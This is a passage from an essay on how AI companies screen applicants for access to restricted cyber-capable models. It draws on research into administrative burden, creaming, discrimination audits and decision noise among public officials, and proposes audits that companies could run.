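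Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, tested this with 118 closures of US Social Security field offices. Staff at these offices help people apply for disability benefits, but examiners in separate state offices make the medical decisions. A closure therefore made applying harder but didn't change who qualified. Deshpande and Li compared areas whose nearest office had just closed with areas whose office would close several years later.

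Applications fell by 10%, but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. In the comparison areas, about 55 of every 100 applicants eventually succeeded. With 10% fewer applicants and 16% fewer successes, that becomes about 46 of 90, or 51%. The success rate would have risen if the extra burden had mostly removed weak claims.

The researchers also sorted applicants by how their claims turned out:

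| Result of the claim | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Never approved | 4.8% |
| Rejected at first, approved on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at first, condition might improve | 17% |
| Approved at first, condition not expected to improve | 3.3% |

The falls in the first and last rows are small enough to be due to chance. Most of the people who gave up had good claims, and the largest fall was among those who would have had to fight for approval. Applications fell by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school, compared with 5% among college graduates.

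Deshpande and Li attribute only 4% of the fall in applications to the longer drive, 54% to crowding at the remaining offices, and the rest to other burdens of switching offices. The crowding doesn't sound severe. The average walk-in wait grew by about five minutes and processing time by 3.4 days, although the number of applications that took more than 40 days to process rose by 70%. Even in areas that kept their own office but had to share it with displaced applicants, applications fell by 4.6%. Applications filed with the help of a representative rose by about a quarter, from a low base, so some people responded to the burden by getting help.

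*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019), a randomised trial of food assistance, had a different result. It covered about 30,000 Pennsylvanians aged 60 or over who probably qualified for food stamps but weren't receiving them. A third, the control group, got nothing new. Another third got a letter and a reminder postcard saying they probably qualified and giving a number to call. The last third got nearly identical mail, but the number led to a non-profit whose staff filled in the application and helped gather the documents.

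Nine months later, 6% of the control group had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and 18% of those who were also offered help by phone. In Herd and Moynihan's terms, the letter cut learning costs and the phone help cut compliance costs as well, and both had been keeping people out. The non-profit's help cost roughly $60 per extra person enrolled, compared with $20 for the letter alone.

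But the people who enrolled because of the letters and phone calls were less needy than those who enrolled without them. They had higher incomes and had been less ill. This fits the economists' theory, since it suggests that the burden had been keeping out people who could better manage without food stamps. However, about 70% of the people who got a letter never called, and they looked needier than those who did.

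So only some burdens screen out the least needy. Deshpande and Li cite an Indonesian experiment in which making households apply in person, instead of enrolling them automatically, screened out richer families. The effect depends largely on whether a burden takes time, money or skill with paperwork, and on who was already close to applying. Both American studies found that modest burdens kept out many people who qualified. In Pennsylvania about 75% of applications succeeded in every group, so making it easier to apply didn't bring in a large number of hopeless claims.

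The comparison with AI access needs care, because AI companies are mainly trying to keep out attackers, not people with little need. Long forms and waits are probably a poor way to do that. A thief who expects to make a fortune with a hacking model will put up with them, while an honest volunteer who wants to check one suspected flaw may not bother. Checks that attackers would struggle to pass, such as proof of identity, are easier to justify than checks that merely take a long time.

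### Do gatekeepers favour the easy cases?

Client sorting means dividing applicants into groups, such as easy, deserving or risky, and treating each group differently. In the best-known form, called creaming, gatekeepers favour the applicants most likely to make the programme look successful.

An American job-training scheme of the 1980s and 1990s, created under the Job Training Partnership Act, set aside 6% of its budget partly to reward local centres whose trainees ended up with jobs and good wages (Barnow and Smith, 2004, *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*). This encouraged creaming, since a centre could earn the reward by admitting people who would have found work anyway.

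Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996), in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, examined everyone who applied to one training centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, over two years. They found that caseworkers preferred the least employable applicants, against the centre's financial interest. Barnow and Smith report that the researchers attributed this to a "social worker mentality" they had noticed in dealing with the staff. The caseworkers seem to have responded to need, but there was only weak evidence that they picked the people who would gain most from training.

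This was one centre, and its staff may have been unusual. Another study, in Tennessee, estimated that the job-placement rate would have been 61.6% instead of 70.7% if eligible people had taken part at random. Creaming could explain some of the gap, but many eligible people had never heard of the programme or didn't want it, and caseworkers had little control over either. Heckman and Smith (2011), in *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?*, therefore followed people through each stage from eligibility to enrolment. They found that eligibility rules and awareness accounted for much of the difference between groups, but they also found some evidence consistent with creaming at the last stage, where staff had the most control.

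The programme that replaced this one in 2000 no longer automatically adjusted its targets for how hard trainees were to place, so a centre had more to lose by taking difficult cases. A brief Labor Department survey of some states found that registrations were half the old level, apparently because local offices were reluctant to register people who might lower their performance figures. Creaming therefore seems to depend on what an organisation rewards and on what its staff care about.

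Experiments also disagree about whom gatekeepers favour. Jilke and Tummers (2018), in *Which Clients are Deserving of Help?*, distinguish three reasons why a worker might think a client deserves help: the client has earned it through effort, needs it, or is likely to succeed with it. The last reason is close to creaming. They showed 349 American teachers three pairs of invented students and asked which student in each pair they would help if they had time for only one. A computer varied each trait independently, so the researchers could separate the effect of poor grades from that of laziness.

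Teachers gave much more weight to need than to effort. They were 34 percentage points more likely to choose a student in the bottom 5% of the class than one in the top 5%, but only 6 points more likely to choose a hard-working student than a somewhat lazy one. However, the students were hypothetical, and teachers may have given the answers they thought a good teacher would give. In addition, only 114 of the 7,500 teachers the researchers first emailed replied, and the researchers found the other participants through a newsletter.

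Guul, Pedersen and Petersen (2021), in *Creaming among Caseworkers*, found nearly the opposite among 1,595 Danish caseworkers. They were most willing to make an extra effort for a client who seemed both competent and motivated, and motivation counted for more than competence. In the survey experiments in *Deservingness and street-level decision-making* (2022), Swedish employment officers fell somewhere in between, giving needier jobseekers more of their time but no better chance of a place on a training programme. Perhaps gatekeepers are generous to the needy with their own attention but more cautious with an expensive place, although three studies in different countries and jobs can't establish that.

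AI companies could repeat the training centres' mistake of rewarding results instead of the difference the programme made. Barnow and Smith reviewed seven studies of whether trainees with better results had also gained more from training, and in six of them the relationship was weak, mixed or missing. The 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic's Glasswing partners found are also a result. A large software company with hundreds of security engineers would have found some of those flaws without Mythos, whereas a volunteer maintainer might have found none. If an AI company judged its programme by the number of flaws found, reviewers would have a reason to admit the large software company first. There is no evidence that Anthropic's reviewers work this way. But they read documents and don't meet applicants, so they may feel less of the sympathy that seems to have guided the caseworkers in Corpus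 Christi.

### The Seattle dialysis committee

Unlike the caseworkers, who could tell themselves that some applicants needed help more than others, a committee in Seattle in the early 1960s had to choose among people who would all die without treatment. In 1960 the physician Belding Scribner had invented a tube that could stay in a patient's arm, which made it possible to use an artificial kidney repeatedly. The city's new dialysis centre opened in 1962 with three machines, enough for about nine patients (Sanford, 2009, *What Scribner Wrought*).

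The county medical society appointed seven unpaid, anonymous citizens to decide who would get a place. They were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. The journalist Alexander's (1962) article in *Life* magazine made them famous. It quotes one of the doctors who briefed them: "We told them frankly that there were no guidelines."

On the doctors' advice, the committee first excluded children and anyone over 45, who were more likely to have complications. It then excluded people from outside Washington state, reasoning that the state's taxpayers had paid for the research. One member admitted that this was arbitrary, "but we had to start somewhere". By Alexander's account, these rules raised each remaining candidate's chances from one in 50 to about one in four, so most of the rationing happened before the committee discussed any individual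 candidate.

For the remaining candidates they considered age, sex, marriage, dependants, income, wealth, education, occupation, emotional stability and "future potential". Alexander pieced together one discussion, about five candidates for two places, from members' memories. The surgeon took a small businessman's active role in his church as a sign of character. The housewife said that a chemist and an accountant had the best education. The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. They chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children. They passed over the chemist, the accountant and a woman from Walla Walla whose family couldn't afford to move to Seattle.

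The members seem to have been conscientious, and they didn't sell places. When the lawyer asked what they should do if a rich person offered to finance the whole programme in return for admitting one candidate, the others wouldn't agree to special treatment, even though the money might have saved more people. But the centre rationed by wealth. Patients had to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years, and a town near Seattle held pancake breakfasts to raise the money for its milkman. Spaeth, a patient who went through the process, recalls that her family needed either adequate insurance or $30,000.

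The best-known criticism came from David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier in a 1967 law review article. They argued that the committee measured people by middle-class suburban values and would have rejected creative nonconformists. The Pacific Northwest, they wrote, was no place for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys" (Sanford quotes the line). This seems fair. The seven members easily recognised churchgoing and a steady job as signs of worth because these resembled their own lives. Public funding, rather than better criteria, ended the problem. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, to people with kidney failure, and the committee no longer had to choose.

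Some AI companies' criteria for access invite similar judgements, although refusing someone a model doesn't condemn them to death and a company can usually add one user without removing another. Google checks for a "record of ethical operations", and OpenAI weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. A reviewer applying either criterion could easily prefer organisations that resemble their own employer. That could disadvantage a brilliant researcher who has no employer or certificate and uses a pseudonym.

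### Who probably loses under the evidence rules?

Companies haven't published who abandons an application or whom they refuse, so the predictions below are inferences from their rules and from research on public services. They mostly concern Anthropic's Red Team Access, which requires more evidence from applicants than any other program whose requirements are public.

Applicants whose work isn't public will probably do worse than equally skilled applicants whose work is. A credit for a publicly listed flaw is easy to check, but an engineer who spends years fixing flaws in a bank's private software may have no such credit. Testers often sign confidentiality agreements that bar them from discussing their best work. Applicants can submit redacted reports in some cases, but Anthropic says that links it can check independently speed up a review, so applicants without public work will probably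 wait longer even when they succeed.

Security controls should cost small teams more per person. Red Team Access has requirements including company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic and background checks. If meeting them cost every firm $15,000, a firm with 75 testers would pay $200 per tester and a firm with three would pay $5,000. Some of the costs grow with the number of staff, so the real difference would be smaller, but a large company has probably paid for most of these controls already. Defense Access, the lowest tier, will also become stricter on 15 December 2026. Organisations will then need phishing-resistant logins and will no longer be able to use long-lived access keys, which are simple to set up but give access to anyone who steals them.

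The minimum registration period for smaller testing firms probably favours established firms over newcomers. The rules also require a company's in-house attack team to prove that the company runs a serious security programme. Government teams are exempt from this condition but must meet the others. The exemption may exist because governments are easy to identify, but a charity's team could work just as carefully and have to meet more conditions.

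Organisations without connections were probably at the greatest disadvantage before there was an application form. Axios reported in June that security companies, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure had been scrambling for access, and that lobbying for Mythos Preview took place behind the scenes. It didn't report whether the lobbying worked. But a company with a government-relations office and a contact at Anthropic could at least make its case, while the maintainer of a small software library might not have known whom to call. The October rules should have reduced this advantage by giving everyone the same form, but it probably survives wherever an AI company still chooses its users by hand.

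These losses should be much smaller for basic defensive work, because Anthropic asks for much less evidence there. If the disability study's findings apply to the higher tier, the applicants most likely to give up are those who could have succeeded on a second attempt, such as a competent small firm whose first application lacks one document.

### Is a track record a sign of honesty?

A security reviewer's preference for established firms resembles creaming, but the reviewer has a better reason for it than a training centre had, because it may prevent an attack. The centre gained only better figures by choosing employable people.

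A track record is also harder to fake than most other evidence. A firm that has tested clients' systems for ten years has had many chances to steal from them, and its business would probably collapse if anyone caught it. A statement of good intentions is easy to write, and a language model can make it persuasive. If reviewers ignored records, they might judge character from a few paragraphs, which would be closer to how the Seattle committee chose.

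The weakness of this argument is that a reviewer learns little about a person from the lack of a track record. Suppose 1,000 people apply and ten are criminals. Of the 990 honest applicants, 600 have a track record, as do two of the criminals. A reviewer who requires one would reject eight criminals and 390 honest people, or about 49 honest people for each criminal. These numbers are invented, but honest people would outnumber criminals among those rejected in any programme where criminals are rare enough. Certificates have the further problem that they are mainly evidence of skill, which makes a criminal more dangerous.

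Whether 49 wrong refusals are too many depends on what one criminal could do with access. Strongly preferring applicants with a track record seems reasonable for a model that writes working exploits, provided that people without one have another way to earn trust. That preference would be excessive when applicants only want to check whether a reported flaw is real. Anthropic's tiers roughly follow this pattern, although individuals have no way to reach the higher tier.

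Data could settle much of the disagreement. The most useful figure would be the rate of misuse among approved users, broken down by the evidence used to approve them. If small firms approved on client references misused the model no more often than accredited firms, the case for making accredited firms' applications so much simpler would be weak. But this figure wouldn't measure how refused applicants would have behaved. To find out, a company could randomly admit some applicants who narrowly missed approval, with tighter limits and closer monitoring, and compare their behaviour with that of users approved in the usual way.

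Companies could also measure the burden of applying. Anthropic's portal could record where people abandon an application. The change on 15 December resembles an office closure because it makes access harder to get and keep from a known date. Anthropic could check whether small organisations drop out more than large ones after it. It could also copy the Pennsylvania trial by offering a random group of applicants help with the paperwork. If the applicants who got help were approved as often as the others and misused the model no more often, the paperwork had been keeping out qualified people without improving safety. Misuse is probably rare, so a single company might need years of cases, or records pooled with its competitors, to get a reliable answer.

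## Do gatekeepers treat some groups worse?

Reviewers often see an applicant's surname or nationality on the same form as their track record, though only the track record is evidence about the applicant's own work. It is hard to tell from a company's records whether surname or nationality affects decisions, because applicants from different groups also differ in experience, employer and paperwork. If a company approved 80% of its American applicants and 60% of its Indonesian ones, its reviewers might be biased, or the Indonesian applicants might have sent weaker evidence.

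An audit study removes this ambiguity by sending gatekeepers matched applications that differ in one trait, such as the name, and comparing the treatment each version receives. Researchers randomly assign the versions to gatekeepers, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the trait. Some audits use actors who apply in person, but *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) reports a concern that training the actors could introduce bias. The main experiments on public officials used emails from invented people instead.

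### How public offices reply

For *What Do I Need to Vote?* (2014), White, Nathan and Faller emailed over 7,000 US election officials two months before the 2012 election, when many states were changing their voter identification rules. Half the emails asked what the sender needed to do to vote, and the other half asked a simpler question about primaries. The senders were called José Martinez, Luis Rodriguez, Greg Walsh or Jake Mueller. Senders with Latino names got fewer replies, and the replies they got to the voting question were less often accurate. Among senders who asked that question, 39% of those with white names got a full and accurate answer, compared with 33% of those with Latino names.

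*Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, 2017) found a gap in replies of about the same size for Black Americans. The researchers emailed 19,079 local offices of six kinds, including school districts, libraries and sheriffs, to ask for opening hours or basic information, such as the documents a parent needs to enrol a child. Sheriffs' offices had the largest gap, at 7 percentage points, and the researchers detected none at job centres.

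Housing officials control access to scarce public housing. Einstein and Glick (2015), in *Does Race Affect Access to Government Services?*, asked 1,017 US housing authorities how to apply and how long the waiting list was. Black applicants got the most replies. Hispanic applicants got the fewest, although the difference between them and white applicants could be due to chance. Officials were also much less likely to greet Hispanic applicants by name.

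Hemker and Rink found in *Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination* (2017) that German welfare offices were about equally likely to answer everyone, but sent worse answers to people who didn't seem German. According to The Local, the researchers sent 408 emails under German, Turkish and Romanian names, asking which documents were required to claim unemployment benefit. An audit that only counted replies would have missed the difference in quality. Somebody who gets an incomplete list may turn up without a required document or give up on the claim.

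| Experiment | Names compared | Share who got a reply | Quality of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | Latino and white | 68.7% and 72.6% | Fully accurate on the harder question: 50.5% and 55% |
| Giulietti and colleagues | Black and white | 68.0% and 71.7% | Cordial: 67.9% and 73.5% |
| Einstein and Glick | Black, Hispanic and white | 60.7%, 52.7% and 57.5% | Greeted by name: 41% of Hispanic and 61% of white senders |
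| Hemker and Rink | Non-German and German | No detectable difference | Lower for non-Germans |

Ordinary Americans behave similarly. In an experiment described by Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, researchers emailed 250,000 members of the public asking them to take a political survey. The odds of a response were 15.5% higher for a white sender than for a Black one. In Giulietti and colleagues' experiment with officials, the odds were about 19% higher. The requests were too different for a close comparison, but a legal duty to treat people equally doesn't seem to have made these officials much fairer than the public.

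The housing results are the least certain. Einstein and Glick's most cautious comparison could rule out only a gap of more than eight points against Black applicants, so they could have missed a four-point gap. The difference in greetings is also doubtful, because researchers who repeated the experiment in 2020 with 2,099 housing agencies found almost no difference. The original study called its Hispanic applicants Santiago and Gabriela Martinez, while the later researchers chose Joe Garcia and Michael Hernandez, partly so that officials would assume they were born in the United States. The first result may have been a fluke, officials may have changed by 2020, or officials in the first study may have been reacting more to signs of immigration than to ethnicity.

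A name can suggest someone's class, religion or age as well as their race, which is a problem for any audit that relies on names. Einstein and Glick point out that an earlier study compared the names DeShawn and Jake, and that almost nobody was called DeShawn before 1970, so part of the gap it found might have been due to DeShawn seeming younger.

Most audits also stop at the first contact, and an official who answers an email politely may still refuse the application. An audit that sends one email to each office can estimate the average gap but can't identify which offices cause it. To identify them, researchers have to send several applications to each decision-maker. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) reanalyses a hiring experiment that sent four applications to each of 1,112 job openings.

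An average can also hide differences within a group. *Missing Results of Discrimination*, a meta-analysis of correspondence audits, criticises experiments that report a racial gap without checking whether it differs between men and women. White and colleagues and Giulietti and colleagues used only male names, so their results may not apply to women. Researchers have pooled 2,928 experimental estimates from hiring and rental housing, but there is much less evidence on frontline officials.

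### Dislike, guesswork or neglect?

A reviewer at an AI company might refuse a security firm from Indonesia for several reasons. He may dislike Indonesians. He may have nothing against them but believe that Indonesian applicants misuse models more often, and judge this firm by that average. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Or he may not recognise the firm's certificate and, with a long queue waiting, not take the ten minutes needed to check how much it should count. The company would need a different remedy in each case.

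Researchers can test whether gatekeepers rely on assumptions about a group by giving them better information about the individual. If officials ignored Black senders because they assumed the senders were poor and would need more help, evidence of a middle-class job should narrow the gap in replies. Six weeks after their first emails, Giulietti and colleagues wrote to the offices again and signed every email as an estate agent. The gap was still 3.7 points. Replies to Black senders were also less cordial, which is hard to explain by a wish to save time because a greeting takes only a second to type. Both results suggest dislike, although some officials may not have noticed the signature.

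The evidence from officials' race is more ambiguous. Giulietti and colleagues estimated that the gap disappeared where Black people made up the largest share of workers. It also seemed smaller among officials whose surnames are common among Black Americans, though there were too few of them for a precise estimate. The researchers interpret this as further evidence of dislike among white officials. But Black officials may find the senders' names more familiar, so the results are also consistent with officials neglecting unfamiliar people.

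Gatekeepers' guesses about people seem to matter more in some other places. In *Roma and Bureaucrats*, Mikula and Montag (2023) designed an experiment at Czech job centres to separate hostility to Roma from prejudice about social class, and found substantial evidence of both. Many Roma face both because Roma tend to have lower social status.

The group averages that gatekeepers rely on may not be accurate, either. In *Priming and Prejudice*, Rueß, Schneider and Vogler (2024) showed German welfare staff a negative news story about benefit fraud by ethnic minorities. The staff then treated Romanian claimants worse, but not Moroccan ones. One article is very little evidence of how often Romanians commit fraud, so it should hardly have changed the staff's estimates. The story may also have stirred up dislike, and it is hard to separate the effects of dislike from those of inaccurate estimates.

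The evidence for neglect is weaker. If officials save effort on unfamiliar people, harder questions should widen the gap. Giulietti and colleagues found the same gap for both types of question. White and colleagues found a gap of 5 points for the harder question and 2 for the easier one, but that difference could be due to chance. Heavy workloads should also widen the gap, but Danish unemployment services kept treating people equally under the strain of Covid-19, according to Poliscidata's summary of a 2026 article by Karoline Larsen Kolstad.

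Still, officials could answer most of these emails in a minute or two, often by pasting a link. Judging an unfamiliar certificate and a redacted test report from another country takes a reviewer much longer, so neglect could matter more in AI access than it did in these experiments.

### Which remedy fits which cause?

If the cause is dislike, an organisation can hide names from the people who decide, or check their decisions. White and colleagues found some evidence that checking works. In 2012, some areas were under federal oversight of their election rules because of the Voting Rights Act, and the Act required others to provide voting information in Spanish. Officials in these areas showed no detectable bias against Latino senders, while officials elsewhere showed a gap of about 5 points. But the government hadn't chosen the areas at random, and when the researchers compared them only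 with similar places, the difference could have been due to chance. In comments published by IZA, a labour economics institute, Michael Vlassopoulos, one of Giulietti's co-authors, suggests making the workforce more diverse. His suggestion rests on the evidence about officials' race, which is ambiguous.

Reviewers who rely on guesswork need better evidence about individuals, such as a reference from a client they can call. Someone senior also needs to decide whether reviewers may use group averages at all, because using even an accurate average is unfair to an honest applicant, who can't control what other people from her country have done.

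Gatekeepers can reduce neglect by giving reviewers more time per file, providing translators, and listing foreign qualifications with their equivalents. Hiding the applicant's name would do little to help a firm whose certificate the reviewer doesn't recognise.

Sometimes a group is treated worse because of an office routine that no individual gatekeeper chose. In February 2026 the German interior ministry published a large study of racism in public institutions by the Research Institute for Social Cohesion (FGZ). The researchers found racial discrimination in every type of authority they examined, tuenews (2026) reports. Yet at four agencies where they surveyed staff, discriminatory attitudes were on average in the lower third of the scale. In the FGZ interview *When the State Discriminates*, one of the researchers gives the example of senior staff telling new colleagues that Muslims should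 always supply extra documents because that is how the agency does things. A newcomer could follow that instruction without hostility, and training to change her attitudes wouldn't remove the routine.

An AI company could develop a similar habit after one bad experience. If a firm misused a model, a manager might tell reviewers to ask every applicant from that firm's country for an extra reference, and reviewers might still be doing so after everyone has forgotten why.

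### Nationality as a rule and as a proxy

The June 2026 directive explicitly based access on nationality. Fairer reviewers wouldn't have helped a foreign applicant, because the rule left them no choice. Only the officials who wrote it could have changed the result. When a rule is explicit, people can at least see what they are objecting to.

A gatekeeper can also use nationality without any rule that mentions it, for instance when judging whether somebody could compel an applicant to hand over its access, as Anthropic's reviewers may do. The worry is reasonable, because an entirely honest engineer may work for a company that her government can give orders to. But the risk depends mostly on where the company operates and who owns it. A reviewer who treats an Iranian-born tester at a Dutch bank as an Iranian applicant has confused her birthplace with her employer's legal position. (A government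 can put pressure on people abroad through relatives at home, so nationality isn't always irrelevant, but that calls for specific evidence.)

Nationality is an even weaker guide to honesty. Suppose that one in 1,000 applicants from one country would misuse a model, and three in 1,000 from another. Applicants from the second country are three times as risky, but a company that refused them all would turn away 997 honest people in every 1,000 to stop the other three. It would do better to look for evidence that distinguishes those three from the rest.

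Other details on the form can stand in for nationality, even when the reviewer never looks at a passport:

- **Language.** An application in awkward English may seem careless or suspicious. Ratzmann, in *No German, no service*, describes how language became an informal barrier at German job centres for migrants from other EU countries, even when they were legally entitled to benefits.
- **Employer.** A reviewer in California has probably heard of a mid-sized American bank and not of a much larger Indonesian one.
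- **Country of qualification.** Anthropic accepts several kinds of credential, but a reviewer can more easily judge one that earlier applicants have used.

Such proxies can persist even when equal treatment is formally guaranteed. LSE's *Same legal status but unequal treatment* (2021) notes that all EU citizens living in another member state should expect the same treatment. In practice, governments have turned very restrictive readings of EU law into administrative routines that limit access to benefits.

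A company could remove some of these cues by dividing the work. One person or program would check the passport, the company registration and any legal restrictions. A second person, who saw only that these checks had succeeded, would judge the evidence of skill and need. The second person couldn't react to a passport photograph, but might still see the applicant's name, since a public credit for finding a flaw usually includes one.

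All of this assumes that company reviewers behave somewhat like public officials. *Racial Discrimination and Street‐Level Managers* suggests that delivering public services through less public organisations may not increase racial discrimination. That is only mildly reassuring about AI companies, because they aren't delivering a public service.

### An audit that an AI company could run

AI companies' rules and announcements don't give refusal rates, overall or by country or type of organisation, so they can't show whether gatekeepers treat some groups worse. The range of countries in Project Glasswing is weak evidence either way without the number of organisations Anthropic considered in each.

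Outside researchers would struggle to repeat the email experiments on AI companies. The United States has thousands of libraries, but only a few companies run trusted-access programmes, so the same small team would receive every fake application. White and colleagues had to drop two states from their analysis, one because officials had discussed the emails and the other because some officials had received several. The researchers would also have to forge identity documents, and if the forgery worked, they would gain access to a model capable of hacking. A company therefore has to take part, preferably with independent researchers designing the test and publishing the results.

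Researchers could start with Anthropic's Red Team Access or its equivalent elsewhere, where reviewers have more evidence to interpret than in the basic tier. They would write realistic applications from invented testing firms, each in two versions that were identical except for the main applicant's name and nationality. They would choose nationalities that no export rule restricts, so that company policy gave no reason to treat the versions differently. Two randomly assigned reviewers would each assess one version. Half the applicants would be women.

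Reviewers normally follow links to confirm an applicant's claims, which they can't do for a firm that doesn't exist. Each file would therefore include a note from the company's verification staff confirming the identity documents, the registration and any public credits. The note makes the test less realistic, and the audit would miss bias in the verification itself, such as a registry search that fails because somebody spelled a foreign name differently.

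The number of files needed depends on how often two reviewers would disagree even about identical files. If the two versions of a file got different answers a fifth of the time, about 630 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points at the conventional 5% significance threshold. A four-point gap, like those in the American email experiments, would need about 980 pairs. If the two versions got different answers two fifths of the time, detecting a five-point gap would take about 1,250 pairs. At 20 minutes a file, the 630-pair study would take 420 hours of reviewers' time, which a large AI company could easily provide.

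The researchers should record more than approvals and refusals, because Hemker and Rink found discrimination only in the quality of the replies. A reviewer might approve both versions but ask one firm for two extra documents, offer it a lower tier or take a week longer.

The same files could help indicate the cause. Hemker and Rink varied five traits at once, and an AI audit could likewise vary the employer's country, the fluency of the English and the origin of the certificates from one pair to the next. Half the pairs could include a strong client reference. If the nationality gap shrank when there was a reference, reviewers were probably guessing about risk. A gap that appeared mainly with unfamiliar certificates would suggest neglect, and a gap that persisted regardless of the evidence would look more like dislike. Detecting a difference between two gaps takes roughly four times as many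 files as detecting a single gap of the same size, so a first study could only suggest an answer.

The study would also need ethical limits. Einstein and Glick wrote their email so that a busy official could answer it with a link, and they didn't follow up. An application for a restricted model takes much longer to assess, so the company should pay for extra hours instead of making real applicants wait. No invented firm should receive working access. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests. The company shouldn't discipline anyone over the results, because each reviewer would see too few test files to be judged reliably. The researchers should be free to publish all their findings except details that would help a forger.

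Reviewers who know about the tests may take more care, so finding no gap would be less informative than finding one. A single audit also can't show whether treatment has since become worse. In a 2015 brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Einstein and Glick recommended repeating audits regularly. AI companies have a particular reason to do this because they change their entry conditions every few months.

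A company could also check for unequal treatment among its real users with what economists call a marginal outcome test. It would compare how often applicants from each country who only just gained approval later misused the model. If borderline Indonesian firms misused it less often than borderline American ones, reviewers had probably demanded more of the Indonesians. The test has to use borderline cases because a country with many excellent applicants would have a low average misuse rate even if reviewers held everyone to the same standard.

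As *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* explains, this kind of test detects bias but not statistical discrimination. Reviewers could pass it even if they asked one country's applicants for stronger evidence because they correctly believed those applicants were riskier. An honest firm from that country would still need stronger evidence than an American firm with the same record.

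## How often would two reviewers decide the same case differently?

Two reviewers with nothing against pseudonyms could still give the bug-bounty hunter different answers. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on the same or equivalent cases, whereas bias is a lean in one direction. If every reviewer at an AI company marked Indonesian firms down by the same amount, their decisions would be biased but not noisy, because any two reviewers would agree. Decisions would be noisy if half the reviewers were too strict with everyone and the other half too lenient, though no nationality would lose out on average. An applicant assigned to a strict reviewer could still be wrongly refused, and she would probably never learn that another reviewer would have approved her.

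AI companies haven't published how often their reviewers disagree, so the evidence comes from other fields. Researchers have measured disagreement among asylum officials, disability examiners, academic reviewers and restaurant inspectors.

### What random assignment reveals

An official with a low approval rate may be strict, or she may get weaker cases. Random assignment rules out the second explanation. If a clerk hands out files without regard to their merits, and each official in an office gets hundreds, they should all get about the same mix. Any gap in their approval rates too large to be chance must then come from the officials.

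*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) applied this reasoning to the US asylum system. It used 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, who interview applicants at regional offices, and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, who hear claims again if an officer doesn't grant them. It compared officials with colleagues in the same office and concentrated on countries whose nationals often win asylum.

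In one office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from zero to 68%. One officer there granted none of 273 Chinese cases, while an officer with the office's average rate would have granted about 41. In Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of a grant with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building.

Some offices were much more consistent than others. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues counted an officer as an outlier if the officer's grant rate was more than 50% above or below the office average. In the most consistent office, 2% of officers were outliers, compared with 51% in the least consistent. This measure makes offices with high grant rates look more consistent. Where the average is 62%, an officer has to grant more than 93% of claims to count as too lenient, but where it is 26%, granting more than 39% is enough. Still, in two offices with similar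 averages of 35% and 38%, 6% and 35% of officers were outliers, so the measure can't explain all of the difference.

Officers could also agree about most countries but disagree about one. In an otherwise consistent office, officers' grant rates for Indian applicants ranged from 3% to 88%, perhaps because they disagreed about how much persecution or fraud there was. Reviewers at an AI company might similarly agree about American firms but disagree about a country whose companies they know little about.

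Asylum grant rates still vary widely between US immigration judges. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a non-profit that analyses US government data, compares judges' decisions over about six years. Individual judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York.

These ranges probably exaggerate the noise, because they compare the two most extreme judges in each court. Judges' caseloads also differ, for instance in how many applicants are detained, as TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) points out. And judges who served in different years worked under different policies. Judges nationwide denied 62.9% of claims between fiscal year 2021 and June 2026, according to TRAC, but 94% in June 2026 alone. A judge who started recently would therefore look harsher than a colleague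 who retired in 2023, even if the two would have decided any case the same way.

### How much does a typical examiner matter?

Most applicants' cases are not decided by the most extreme official in an office, and *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) gives a better idea of what happens to them. It covers 2.2 million applications for US disability insurance from 2005 and 2006, decided by about 8,700 examiners. In the 12 offices whose managers the researchers interviewed, software assigned nearly every new file to the next available examiner. The main exceptions were terminal illnesses and files that some offices picked out for trainees. The researchers adjusted for the type of illness.

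For an estimated 60% of applicants, the strictest imaginable examiner would have refused the first application and the most lenient would have approved it. After appeals and new applications, the choice between those two examiners would still have changed the final outcome for 23%. Most examiners were close to their office's average, however. If an average examiner had decided every case, only about 2% of applicants would have had a different final outcome. By the same arithmetic, about 5% would have received a different first decision.

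So noise can be large at the extremes and modest for most people. However, these estimates measure only differences in strictness, because Maestas and colleagues assume that a lenient examiner would approve everyone a strict one would. Two examiners could each approve 30% of applicants but choose entirely different people, and so disagree about 60% of the files. To detect this kind of noise, researchers need two people to judge the same file.

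### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how often two groups of reviewers disagree about the same submission. Its reviewers judge research papers, not applications to use AI, but like company reviewers they work from documents, and the authors' names are hidden. In 2014 the conference's chairs sent a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, each with at least three reviewers per paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers.

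The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers and didn't tell the reviewers which ones they had duplicated. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them. If the committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. The 23% figure includes 118 papers that were withdrawn after the first reviews and counted as agreements. Without those papers, the rate would be nearly 27%. Some disagreements were close calls, and counting borderline decisions as consistent lowers the rate to 16%.

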